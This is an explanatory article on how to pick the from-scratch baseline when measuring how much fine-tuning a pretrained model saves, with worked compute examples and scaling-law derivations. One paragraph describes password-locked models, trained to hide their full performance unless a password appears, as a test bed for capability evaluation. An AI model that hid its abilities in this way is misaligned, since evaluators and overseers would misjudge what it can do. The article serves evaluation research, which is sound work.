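# Choosing the from-scratch model in fine-tuning savings comparisons

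## What does a fine-tuning savings comparison measure?

A fine-tuning savings comparison is an experiment on two AI models that learn the same task from different starting points. One has already gone through pretraining, the first and usually most resource-intensive phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large and varied collection. It is then fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrower task or domain. The other, the from-scratch model, has had no pretraining, so its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) start out as random values. The experimenter trains both until they do the task equally well, then compares the resources the two runs used.

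*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), a theoretical paper on small neural networks, reports that pretraining followed by fine-tuning consistently beats training from scratch on the target task. People disagree about how to interpret this advantage. Suppose a pretrained model picks up a task after a hundredth of the training that a new model needs. One interpretation is that the capability was already latent, meaning that the model had it although ordinary prompting did not show it, and fine-tuning elicited it. The other is that fine-tuning taught the model the capability, and pretraining only reduced the training needed to do so.

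### Loss, compute and the savings ratio

To check that two language models perform "equally well", experimenters usually compare their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines the loss on a single example as −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct output y after the input x. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. A model that gives the correct output a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, and one that gives it a probability of one eighth has a loss of 3 bits. Experimenters report the average loss over examples that the model did not train on. The target level is the loss, or sometimes the task score, that both models must reach before anyone compares the resources used to train them.

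The costs themselves come in several units. Experimenters can count training examples, or tokens, the words and pieces of words in which language models process text. Or they can count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, which for a standard language model is roughly

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where the parameters are the weights again. The 6 has a simple origin. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes 2 + 4 operations per parameter per token.

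The savings ratio is the amount of training needed to reach the target level from scratch, divided by the amount needed to reach it by fine-tuning, with both measured in the same stated unit. In an invented example, a language model with 1 billion parameters has been pretrained on 20 billion tokens of general text. The task is to predict the moves in chess games written as text, and the target level is a loss of 1.5 bits per token.

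- The pretrained model gets there after fine-tuning on 20 million tokens of chess games, at a cost of 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁷ = 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations.
- A from-scratch model of the same size gets there after 2 billion tokens of chess games, at a cost of 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁹ = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The savings ratio is 100 in compute. It is the same in tokens because the two models are the same size. With a smaller from-scratch model, the two ratios would differ.

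### The older savings measure

Psychologists were using savings as evidence of hidden retention long before there were neural networks. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), learned lists of nonsense syllables, let some time pass, and then learned the same lists again. His measure was how much less work the second learning took. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* gives it as

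Q(t) = (L − Lₜ) / L,

where L is the time or number of repetitions that the first learning took and Lₜ is what relearning took after a delay t. If relearning takes half as long, savings are 0.5. If it takes just as long as the first time, they are 0, and if the learner still knows the whole list they are 1. The measure can be positive even when the learner cannot recall a single syllable unaided, which is why it makes such an inviting model for work on latent capabilities.

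A savings ratio of R converts to Q = 1 − 1/R on the other scale, so the chess example has savings of 0.99.

Fine-tuning savings comparisons differ from Ebbinghaus's in their baseline. His L and Lₜ come from the same person learning the same list, so no second learner was needed to find out how hard the list was at first. A pretrained model has no such L. If it can predict chess moves at all, it learned to do so somewhere in 20 billion tokens of mixed data, and the training logs don't record how much of the training went into chess. An experimenter who wants to know how much training the task takes to learn for the first time has to build and train another learner, and must decide what kind of learner it should be.

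### Why capability evaluators want a ratio

Developers and outside testers evaluate models partly to find out whether they could do something dangerous, such as help write malware. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task or that the testers did not find the right prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes a controlled version of this problem. The researchers trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a particular password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on the task can bring out the stronger performance without the password, and is more robust than simple prompting, so evaluators have good reason to fine-tune before they conclude that a model lacks a capability.

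Whether a capability is latent or absent matters for policy. Donoway and colleagues point out that someone with little money and little data may be able to bring out a latent capability, whereas teaching a model a new one presents a higher and more predictable barrier. They add that the two cases can look identical before fine-tuning, because both may produce the same zero-shot score (the score on a prompt with no worked examples). Accuracy after fine-tuning does not separate them either, since both kinds of model improve with more data. The obvious remaining thing to measure is how much fine-tuning the improvement takes.

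There is some evidence that prior knowledge reduces the amount of fine-tuning a model needs. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tested pairs of medical terms and their identifier codes. Where the pretrained model had some latent knowledge of a pair, learning was over by the tenth pass through the fine-tuning data. Where it had none, the model was still acquiring new pairs through the twentieth. *Bits That Count* measures bits of information instead of compute and reports a far bigger gap. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases a few bits from a single example were enough to unlock a large part of that performance. Both results concern how prior knowledge affects later learning. An evaluator who sees only that a model needed little fine-tuning has to infer from this that it had prior knowledge,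 which is harder.

With enough data and compute, fine-tuning can make a model do almost anything that a network of its size can do. For example, fine-tuning a language model on a billion tokens of virology papers will very probably raise its virology score, whatever the score was before. If an evaluator counts every success after fine-tuning as a latent capability, then the from-scratch model in the chess example has a latent capability for chess while its weights are still random, because 2 billion tokens of training will bring it out. Every large enough network would have every learnable capability, so reporting that a particular model had one would be uninformative. This is the trivialisation objection to treating fine-tuned success as proof of latent capability.

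A savings requirement is meant to rule out randomly initialised networks by requiring fine-tuning to use far fewer resources than learning the task from scratch. A randomly initialised network cannot pass, because its savings ratio is 1 when it is compared with a from-scratch model of the same design, trained in the same way. A ratio of 100 may still not be enough to show that a pretrained model already had the capability, since a network can also learn from limited data a feature that its pretraining never supplied. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* proves this for a simple case.

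The same problem arises without any fine-tuning. A language model gives some probability to a vast number of token sequences, so strictly speaking it "could" already produce many answers that it will never give in practice. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, conclude that strict possibility is too weak a test and replace it with accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and optimisation. Training that makes those behaviours more likely is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation. Whether a behaviour counts as accessible depends on the budget. One that turns up once in a thousand samples is accessible to a tester who draws ten thousand but not to one who draws ten. Li and Liu accept this, and describe accessible support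 as a diagnostic concept without a unique estimator. Savings ratios similarly depend on the choice of comparison model.

### A conditional analysis of capability

All this assumes some idea of what it means for a model to have a capability. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) give the most careful account in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They start from a view they think most practitioners already hold, that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some background conditions. These conditions include the wording of the prompt, the way software splits the text into tokens, and the procedure for sampling an output. The view usefully separates competence from performance, because a model that fails under one prompt may succeed under another.

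They object that it counts coincidental successes. If a model is told to answer 57 whatever comes next and is then asked for 23 + 34, its answer is right, but it has not added anything. So they add a condition, borrowed from a long philosophical tradition of explaining abilities by what an agent would do if it tried. On their analysis, a model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which its output reliably succeeds if the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. They describe a model whose output is best explained this way as "trying", without assuming that it has a will.

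For practical use, the paper suggests a behavioural test of whether a model is trying to do the task. The output should change when the tester changes something relevant to the task (23 becomes 24) and stay the same when the change is irrelevant ("what is" becomes "what is the sum of"). An evaluator collects outputs under several sets of background conditions, discards those that fail the test, and checks how often the rest are correct. The paper acknowledges that the test is coarse and that assessing some capabilities will require looking inside the model.

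Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters, so fine-tuning, which changes the parameters, produces a second model. The second model may be able to do things the first could not. This distinction protects the analysis from a well-known problem with conditional accounts. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis considers an object that lacks a disposition until someone tests for it, when the test itself gives the object the disposition in time to display it. The conditional "if tested, it would respond" is true even though the untested object lacks the disposition. Fine-tuning a model on a task to see whether it can do that task looks uncomfortably like such a test. The analysis leaves weight changes out of the background conditions, so it doesn't have to count success after fine-tuning as something the original model could do.

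### Two yardsticks for cheap fine-tuning

Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new one, but they allow in a footnote that fine-tuning can still be evidence about the original model. They treat it as new because tuning an existing model is not different in kind from training a new one that happens to start from the old one's weights, and "the difference between tuning and training proper is a matter of degree". If a model starts doing a task after fine-tuning with very little compute, relative for instance to the compute of its original training, that is indirect evidence that it already had the ability. Limited fine-tuning might therefore stand in for a long search for the right prompt, and the compute it takes might serve as a measure of how hard the capability is to elicit.

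By their own definition, the original model had the ability only if some set of background conditions would have shown it without changing the weights. If a little fine-tuning produces the ability, that is evidence that such conditions exist, perhaps a prompt that nobody has found. For a password-locked model, the prompt containing the password meets this definition. For other models, the inference is uncertain. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Such a small change makes elicitation the natural guess, but it does not establish that any prompt would have done the same.

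Harding and Sharadin compare the resources needed to fine-tune a model with those used to train it originally. They make a similar comparison in their main text, where one reason they give for thinking that training on human feedback leaves underlying capabilities alone is that it involves far fewer parameter updates than earlier training. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, uses a similar comparison to define capability. It counts a model as capable of a task if fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining used can make it do the task. The researchers used this criterion to argue that Codex could write less buggy code than it did. Their argument partly relied on the assumption that the model could easily be fine-tuned to detect an instruction to write correct code, but they did not run the fine-tuning to check.

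A from-scratch comparison instead uses the compute needed to learn the task anew, and the two measures can give very different results. The table keeps the invented 1-billion-parameter model, whose pretraining took 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, and adds two more invented tasks. All from-scratch models are the same size as the pretrained one.

| Task | Fine-tuning compute | As a share of pretraining | From-scratch compute | Savings ratio |
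|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting chess moves | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.1% | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 100 |
| Reversing a string of letters | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.1% | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| Writing formal proofs | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 20% | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 50 |

Chess and string reversal both took the model equally little compute to learn relative to its original training, so both look latent. But a network with random weights learns to reverse strings just as fast, so pretraining contributed nothing to string reversal that the comparison can detect. Formal proofs show the opposite pattern. Learning them took a fifth of the original training compute, which is hardly "very little", but a new model would have needed fifty times as much compute as the fine-tuning used.

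The algebra shows what is going on. Write F for the fine-tuning cost, P for the pretraining cost and S for the from-scratch cost. Then

S/F = (S/P) ÷ (F/P).

A small F/P gives a large savings ratio only if S/P is not also small. Anyone who reads "0.1% of pretraining" as a large saving is assuming, usually without saying so, that learning the task from scratch would take an appreciable fraction of the pretraining compute. That is often false for a narrow task. F/P also shrinks whenever P grows, even if the extra pretraining is unrelated to the task. If 180 billion tokens of cooking text were added to the pretraining data and made chess no easier to learn, the chess figure would fall from 0.1% to 0.01%. For a model with a very large pretraining budget, almost any fine-tuning run that an evaluator could run will use a very small fraction of the pretraining compute.

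The footnote's measure is practical because the developer already knows P and doesn't need a second training run. Like the measure in Ebbinghaus, it uses a single learner, but it doesn't keep the material the same. P covers everything the model learned, whereas L covered only the syllables that the learner later relearned. A from-scratch comparison uses the right material but introduces a different learner. The footnote's "e.g." also leaves room for other baselines, so the conditional analysis allows S to be used instead of P.

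### What the experimenter has to choose

S is not a fact about the task alone, however. It is the cost for some particular new model, trained in some particular way, and the savings ratio has no value until someone settles at least the following:

- The architecture. The from-scratch model may copy the pretrained model's design, or use one that suits the task better.
- The size. A network large enough to absorb general text may be a wasteful tool for predicting chess moves, and compute depends on parameters as well as tokens.
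- The data. The from-scratch model may see exactly the examples that the fine-tuned model saw, or a larger supply of the same kind, or other material too.
- The length of training, along with the care that goes into settings such as the learning rate. A carelessly trained from-scratch model makes any pretrained model look gifted.
- The accounting, which is to say whether the fine-tuned model's bill includes none, all or a share of its pretraining compute.
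- The target level. The two models improve at different rates, so the ratio at a loss of 2 bits need not be the ratio at 1.5, and if the from-scratch model never gets to 1.5 there is no finite ratio to report.

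## Should the from-scratch model copy the pretrained model's architecture and size?

Copying both makes for the cleanest experiment, because the two networks then differ only in their starting weights. The experimenter keeps the pretrained model's architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections that turns an input into an output) and number of parameters, but replaces the trained weights with random ones. If the pretrained network reaches the target level with a hundredth of the training, pretraining must account for the gap.

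Copying also ensures that a network with random weights fails the savings requirement. Such a network would pass if the from-scratch model had a worse design. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A transformer with no pretraining could therefore show a savings ratio of 29 if the from-scratch model were an LSTM.

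People who want a free choice of architecture are asking how much training the task requires, and the copy is only one of the models that could learn it. Suppose, in the chess example, that a new network with 100 million parameters, a tenth of the copy's size, also reaches 1.5 bits per token, but needs 4 billion tokens of chess games where the copy needed 2 billion. Training it takes 6 × 10⁸ × 4 × 10⁹ = 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. With the same pretrained model and target level, the savings ratio drops from 100 to 20 in compute but rises from 100 to 200 in tokens.

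A good reason to copy the pretrained model's size is that comparing compute across sizes penalises the larger model. An evaluator who infers a latent capability from a large saving reasons that the fine-tuning run was too small to have taught the task, so the model must have had the capability already. But whether a run is too small depends on the network being taught. A 1-million-parameter network might learn to reverse strings from the same 20 million tokens that a billion-parameter pretrained model used, with a thousandth of the compute. That wouldn't show that the fine-tuning run had a thousand times more compute than it needed to teach the pretrained model, because the larger network needs a thousand times as much arithmetic for each token.

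A from-scratch copy of the pretrained model may learn slowly for reasons that have little to do with how hard the task is. Its architecture may suit the task badly, or it may have far more parameters than it can use with the available data. (Some gaps between architectures disappear after self-pretraining, in which each new model first learns to predict the task's own training data.) An evaluator would then mistake the copy's slow learning for evidence of the pretrained model's knowledge.

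### Effective data transferred

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) carried out the founding study of same-size comparisons, *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They trained transformers to predict Python code. Some models started from random weights, some had been pretrained on ordinary text, and some had been pretrained on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. The text came to 24 billion characters and the Python to 22 billion, and the team held back 3% of the Python for testing. Model sizes and amounts of Python each spanned four orders of magnitude.

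The team then asked how much Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to match each fine-tuned model's loss. D_F is the amount of Python, in characters, that the fine-tuned model trained on. The effective data transferred, D_T, is the amount that the from-scratch model would need on top of D_F. The team calls (D_F + D_T)/D_F the effective data multiplier. It is therefore a savings ratio counted in characters of target-domain data, and it equals the savings ratio in compute only if both models make the same number of passes through their data.

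D_T turned out to follow a simple law:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β,

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. For pretraining on text, the fit gave k = 1.9 × 10⁴, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. For the mix of text and code, it gave k = 2.1 × 10⁵, α = 0.096 and the same β. The law holds when Python is scarce. Hernandez and colleagues define D(N) as the amount of Python that gets a model of size N to 99% of the performance it would have with unlimited Python, and they count data as scarce when D_F is at most a tenth of that.

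Take a model with 40 million parameters, pretrained on text, and fine-tune it on 300,000 characters of Python, which is several thousand lines. Then

D_T = 1.9 × 10⁴ × (3 × 10⁵)^0.18 × (4 × 10⁷)^0.38 ≈ 1.9 × 10⁴ × 9.68 × 774 ≈ 1.42 × 10⁸.

A new model of the same size would need about 142 million more characters to do as well. Since D_T is so much larger than D_F here, the multiplier is close to D_T/D_F, or about 475. The same calculation for other cases gives:

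| Pretraining data | Parameters | Fine-tuning data (characters) | D_T (characters) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 40 million | 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| Text | 1 billion | 300,000 | 484 million | 1,610 |
| Text and other code | 40 million | 300,000 | 546 million | 1,820 |
| Text | 40 million | 3 million | 215 million | 72 |

These ratios are approximate. For the case in the first row, the paper reports a multiplier of about 1,000, read from its own graph, which is twice what the law gives. An error of that size for a single model isn't alarming, because one formula has to cover every model size and amount of data. But it means that only the rough magnitude of such a ratio is reliable.

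Replacing half of the pretraining text with code helped the small model slightly more than making it 25 times larger. Using ten times as much fine-tuning data cut the multiplier by a factor of about 6.6. The claim that "pretraining saves 99.8% of the data" is accurate for the first row but wrong for the last, even though both use the same pretrained model and programming language.

Later researchers have kept the same-size design. In particle physics, *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) compares random starting weights with four pretraining mixtures at twelve model sizes, with five repetitions of every combination, for 300 runs in all. Matching the sizes makes such a study interpretable, since at each size the researchers have varied only what came before fine-tuning.

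The law may not transfer so well to other domains. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applies the same formula to models that interpret recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Fine-tuning reduced the data needed on all six tasks tested, but on three of them the exponent on fine-tuning data was 1.78, 1.85 and 2.59, against 0.18 for text to Python. An exponent above 1 reverses the trend in the table. With 1.78, ten times as much fine-tuning data makes the multiplier six times larger. The interpretations also conflict. Hernandez and colleagues take a small exponent as a sign that the pretraining and fine-tuning data are close to each other, whereas the large exponents in the heart study occur on tasks that share similar diagnostic standards. The Python coefficients are therefore unsuitable for estimating a saving on chess or virology.

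### Why the ratio grows with the size of the pair

The multiplier in the table rises from 475 to 1,610 when both networks grow from 40 million parameters to 1 billion. Part of this 3.4-fold rise may well occur because the larger pretrained model has learned more about Python, but another part, at least when the experimenter counts compute, comes from the from-scratch model.

In the 2021 study, from-scratch models trained on a small, fixed amount of Python had too little data to benefit from extra parameters beyond a certain size. Pretrained models fine-tuned on the same amount kept improving as they grew. Enlarging both models together therefore lowers the fine-tuned model's loss, which is the target the from-scratch copy has to reach, but helps the copy little or not at all. The copy can then catch up only by training on much more Python.

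This is a fair description of the savings in characters, since the larger pretrained model did get more out of its 300,000 characters, but copying its size distorts the savings in compute. Where the from-scratch loss is flat, networks of 40 million and 1 billion parameters reach the same loss from the same data, but the larger one uses 25 times as many operations. If a network with 100 million parameters could match the fine-tuned billion-parameter model after training on the same 484 million characters, in the same number of passes, the savings ratio in compute would be 161 instead of 1,610. We can't tell from the law whether it could, because every measurement behind the law compares networks of equal size. Finding the best size for a given compute budget is a question for compute-optimal scaling laws.

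Hernandez and colleagues plotted loss against the compute used in fine-tuning or from-scratch training, excluding pretraining compute. With 300 million characters of Python, fine-tuned models did better for the same compute, and their lead widened greatly as the networks grew. With 10 billion characters, the best loss any model size achieved for a given amount of compute was about the same with or without pretraining. Individual fine-tuned models stayed close to that best loss for most of their training, whereas each from-scratch model reached it only briefly.

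When Python data is plentiful, an experimenter who can choose the from-scratch model's size should find next to no saving. One who copies the pretrained model's size will find a saving at most target levels, because that size is wrong for most targets. This saving is real and would matter to anyone who had to use a network of exactly that size, but it is poor evidence that Python was already in the pretrained model.

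### When pretraining makes a model worse

In the same study, pretraining on text hurt the smallest models when they had enough Python to train on. With more than 100 million characters of Python, 1-million-parameter models did better starting from random weights. Small fine-tuned models never caught up with their from-scratch copies, even when trained on 10 or 100 times D(N). Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, meaning that after pretraining the weights no longer adapt well to new data. In the terms of the law, D_T is negative, because the pretrained model performs as if it had seen less Python than it has.

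If the target is the from-scratch model's final loss, an ossified model can't reach it with any amount of fine-tuning, so its savings ratio is zero. But according to the law, the same model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python would have a multiplier of about 120. Anything the model learned about the structure of code from text is the same in both cases, because it learned it before fine-tuning. A pretrained model may therefore have relevant knowledge despite a ratio below 1, or lack part of the capability despite a high ratio.

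It is unclear how far ossification extends. The team compared pretraining in these cases to a particularly bad set of starting weights, and accepted that better training settings might have rescued the fine-tuned models. They didn't investigate this, and thought it entirely possible that large models would behave differently. Results from networks with a million parameters are weak evidence about networks with hundreds of billions.

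Training settings are a weakness of the whole study, as its authors admit. They took their hyperparameters (the learning rate, batch size and other settings fixed before training) from earlier work on training language models from scratch on English, and did not tune them for code, fine-tuning or small datasets. They tried a few other learning rates for larger models fine-tuned on little data and found no improvement, but they did not search thoroughly.

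Each run began with a warm-up of 3,000 steps, during which the learning rate climbs gradually to its full value. This hurt training on the small datasets, which ended before the warm-up did. At 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, the warm-up covers about 1.6 billion tokens, or thousands of passes through 300,000 characters of code.

The direction of the resulting error is hard to guess, because better settings for the from-scratch models would lower D_T, while better settings for fine-tuning would raise it. One hint that the from-scratch settings fell short is that the team could not fit its from-scratch Python runs with a formula that had worked well for English, and suspected that more careful tuning would have produced a good fit. If so, the from-scratch models could have performed better, and the multipliers in the table are somewhat too high.

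### How far may free choice go?

Once the from-scratch model may differ from the pretrained model in size, there is no obvious limit on how else it may differ. A smaller transformer seems harmless, and so does an older design if it learns the task with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that LSTMs and convolutional networks can be more efficient than transformers at small scale. A chess network might receive the board as an 8 × 8 grid instead of as text, and an arithmetic network might have a built-in mechanism for carrying digits.

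In the extreme case, the from-scratch model could be an ordinary program for adding numbers, which a person can write in a few lines and which needs no training. The savings ratio for addition would then be zero for every pretrained model, even one that adds perfectly after a single fine-tuning example, so no model could have a latent capability for arithmetic. This is the opposite of the trivialisation objection, under which every large network had every learnable capability.

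The program is a bad comparison because it doesn't learn addition. Its author already knew how to add and wrote that knowledge into it. An architecture with a carrying mechanism contains part of the same knowledge, which the formula for training compute leaves out because it counts only parameters and tokens. A reasonable requirement is that the from-scratch model learn whatever is specific to the task from its training data. One way to check is to train the same design on a neighbouring task. A small transformer that learns addition can also learn to subtract or to sort digits, while the hand-written adder can't learn either. A network with a carrying mechanism might manage subtraction but would probably be no help with sorting. It is a borderline case, so an experimenter who uses one should also report results for a plainer network.

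When a team can choose the from-scratch model freely, the comparison also leaves out the human effort spent finding a good design. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimated that in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. That figure comes from one heavily optimised task and won't transfer to others, but it gives an idea of how much work can go into a training run that uses little compute. If the team tries fifty designs and reports only the run that used the least compute, the comparison also leaves out the compute used by the other forty-nine.

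The speed contest also shows how much a designer can gain without hard-coding the answer. In October 2026, Brunborg cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 (*N-gram hinted language modeling*, 2026). His system builds a lookup table of which tokens follow each short sequence of tokens in the training data. The network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some rare passages, including ones from *Moby-Dick* and the Book of Revelation, a model without hints had a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, compared with 0.03 to 0.19 for the record-setting model.

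This system passes the test for a from-scratch model that the hand-written adder fails, because everything in its table comes from training data. But the usual formula for training compute fits it badly, since looking up a sequence in a table involves almost no arithmetic on parameters. The choice of unit also matters even more than usual. The new system takes one-sixth as many seconds as the previous record, but its table covers 37 billion tokens, whereas the record-holder of early 2025 trained on 0.73 billion. Anyone who counts such hybrids as from-scratch models has to say whether text that goes only into the table counts as training data.

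Under free choice, the from-scratch figure is also never final, because it comes from the most efficient learner found so far. Gundlach and colleagues concede that thorough tuning might have improved their LSTMs, and note that the field took many years to work out how best to scale transformers. A task may be learnable with much less than any measured amount, so a savings ratio from a free-choice comparison is an upper limit that a better design could lower.

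### The date of the training recipe

Model designs keep improving. Using results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If a new network can learn the same task with less compute each year, the savings ratio shrinks even though the pretrained model has not changed.

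The public speed contest shows this in detail. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, set the task of training a language model on eight H100 chips until it reaches a loss of 3.28 nats (about 4.7 bits) per token on a fixed sample of web text. A reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, reached that loss in May 2024 after 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens. By early 2025 the record was 3 minutes and 0.73 billion tokens. The number of tokens fell by almost the same factor as the time, so most of the gain at that stage came from networks that learned more from each token rather than from faster code.

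According to METR (2026), 36 contributors had set 77 records by March 2026 and cut the time to 1.43 minutes. Brunborg's 6.7 seconds is about 400 times faster than the starting point, on the same chips and with the same target.

In METR's breakdown of the records, techniques that contributors took from existing papers and software libraries accounted for a 6.7-fold speedup, out of 31-fold in total. Most of the early records came from catching up with published research. An experimenter who had used the May 2024 code as the from-scratch model would have overstated the training time needed from scratch several times over, even relative to what was possible with techniques already published at the time.

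The contest uses one small model and one dataset, and its fastest methods may be specific to that setup. Jordan expects that some of them, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, will not work at larger scale. When he applied the October 2024 recipe to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training was 2.5 times cheaper than the baseline. At the original size of 124 million parameters, recipes from the same date were around 3.5 times faster than the baseline for that size.

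Estimates over longer periods are lower than the contest suggests. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the gain at about 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and the model size stay fixed. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation that training a model of GPT-2's quality cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, which means the cost fell roughly 2.5-fold a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper and faster chips, so the rate is too high for a savings ratio in compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. That figure includes improvements in the training that follows pretraining, so it doesn't measure how fast the compute needed to train a new model to a fixed loss is falling.

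Gundlach and colleagues found that the rate depends heavily on the training run's compute. For small runs, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year at most. They estimated a 3,360-fold gain when they extrapolated to around 10²² operations, the compute that notable models typically used by 2023. Nearly all of the difference came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the move from LSTMs to transformers, and a better balance between model size and data. Ho and colleagues had cautioned that their average might not apply to very small models.

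The next table applies these rates to the chess example, assuming that fine-tuning costs the same as before and only the from-scratch model benefits from three years of progress.

| Basis for the rate | Yearly fall in from-scratch cost | Savings ratio after three years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | at most 1.5-fold | 28 or more |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6-fold | 24 |
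| Gundlach and colleagues, typical notable models | 2.1-fold | 11 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7-fold | 5 |

The ratio would drop below 1 at the fast end of Ho and colleagues' interval. For a narrow task like chess, the upper rows are the better guide, because the from-scratch run in the example uses only about 10¹⁹ operations. Even in those rows, a saving that looked decisive when the pretrained model came out has shrunk by about three quarters.

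The assumption about fine-tuning is too harsh in one respect, because some improvements help both models. Muon, an optimiser (a procedure for adjusting the weights) that came out of the speed contest, gets the same result from about a third less data by Jordan's estimate. If it helped fine-tuning as much as from-scratch training, the ratio would not change. Improvements in architecture don't carry over to the pretrained model in this way, because its existing weights can't be expected to keep working in a new arrangement of layers. They can therefore help a from-scratch model whose architecture is freely chosen, but not one that copies the pretrained model's architecture.

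Never updating the from-scratch recipe would cause the opposite problem. Gundlach and colleagues show that one series of transformers appears to gain about 63% in efficiency every year when measured against LSTMs, but shows no growth when measured against ordinary transformers. An evaluator who always used a 2017 from-scratch model would find larger savings with each new generation of pretrained models, partly because their architectures had improved, and might mistake the increase for growth in latent capabilities.

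Which date to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. A regulator deciding today whether to restrict a model released in 2023 should consider the cost of training a replacement today, since anyone denied access to the old model could train one instead. For a claim about what the model had learned by its release, a copy of its architecture trained with the best methods of 2023 is the fairer comparison, because later inventions are irrelevant.

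## What do compute-optimal scaling laws imply for the from-scratch model?

An experimenter who decides against a copy has to find the size at which training from scratch takes the least compute. Training networks of every plausible size is infeasible for large models, so researchers can instead use a scaling law, a formula fitted to many finished training runs that predicts the loss of a model of any size after any amount of training. With this formula, they can calculate how to split a fixed amount of compute between parameters and training tokens to get the lowest loss. A model trained with that split is compute-optimal.

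The problem in a savings comparison is slightly different, because the experimenter wants to know the least compute needed to reach the fine-tuned model's loss with any model trained from scratch.

### The loss law and the best split

Most current work uses a formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters are constants estimated from training runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. Because the terms simply add up, no amount of data can compensate for a small network. However long it trains, its loss stays above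 E + A/N^α.

To find the best split for a fixed amount of compute C, recall that C ≈ 6ND, so D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the law leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(C/6)^(−β)·N^β.

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying through by N gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At the best split, then, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by exactly as much as 1% more tokens. If parameters helped more, it would pay to train a larger model on less text. Solving for the two quantities gives

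N* = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D* = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

When α and β are equal, the optimal model size and number of training tokens both grow as the square root of compute, so with four times the compute, the optimal model is twice as large and trained on twice as many tokens.

### The least compute for a given loss

If the target loss L is fixed instead, the experimenter wants the smallest training compute, 6ND, for which A/N^α + B/D^β = R, where R = L − E is the part of the target loss that training can reduce.

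The same condition holds at the solution. Suppose that a run has the best possible loss for its compute. If some cheaper run reached the same loss, adding the leftover compute to it would take the loss lower still, which contradicts the assumption. So αA/N^α = βB/D^β here too, and since the two terms add up to R, the first must be β/(α+β) of it and the second α/(α+β). That gives

N* = [A(α+β)/(βR)]^(1/α) and D* = [B(α+β)/(αR)]^(1/β).

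The least from-scratch compute is S = 6N*D*, which is proportional to R^−(1/α + 1/β).

With the best available constants, that exponent is about −5.6, so halving the reducible loss takes 49 times as much compute. The savings ratio is therefore very sensitive to the target loss. At a reducible loss of 0.25, an error of 0.01 in the measured loss changes the from-scratch compute by about a quarter.

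### A 7-billion-parameter example

The constants come from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, who fitted the law to 240 of DeepMind's training runs:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Losses are in nats per token, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

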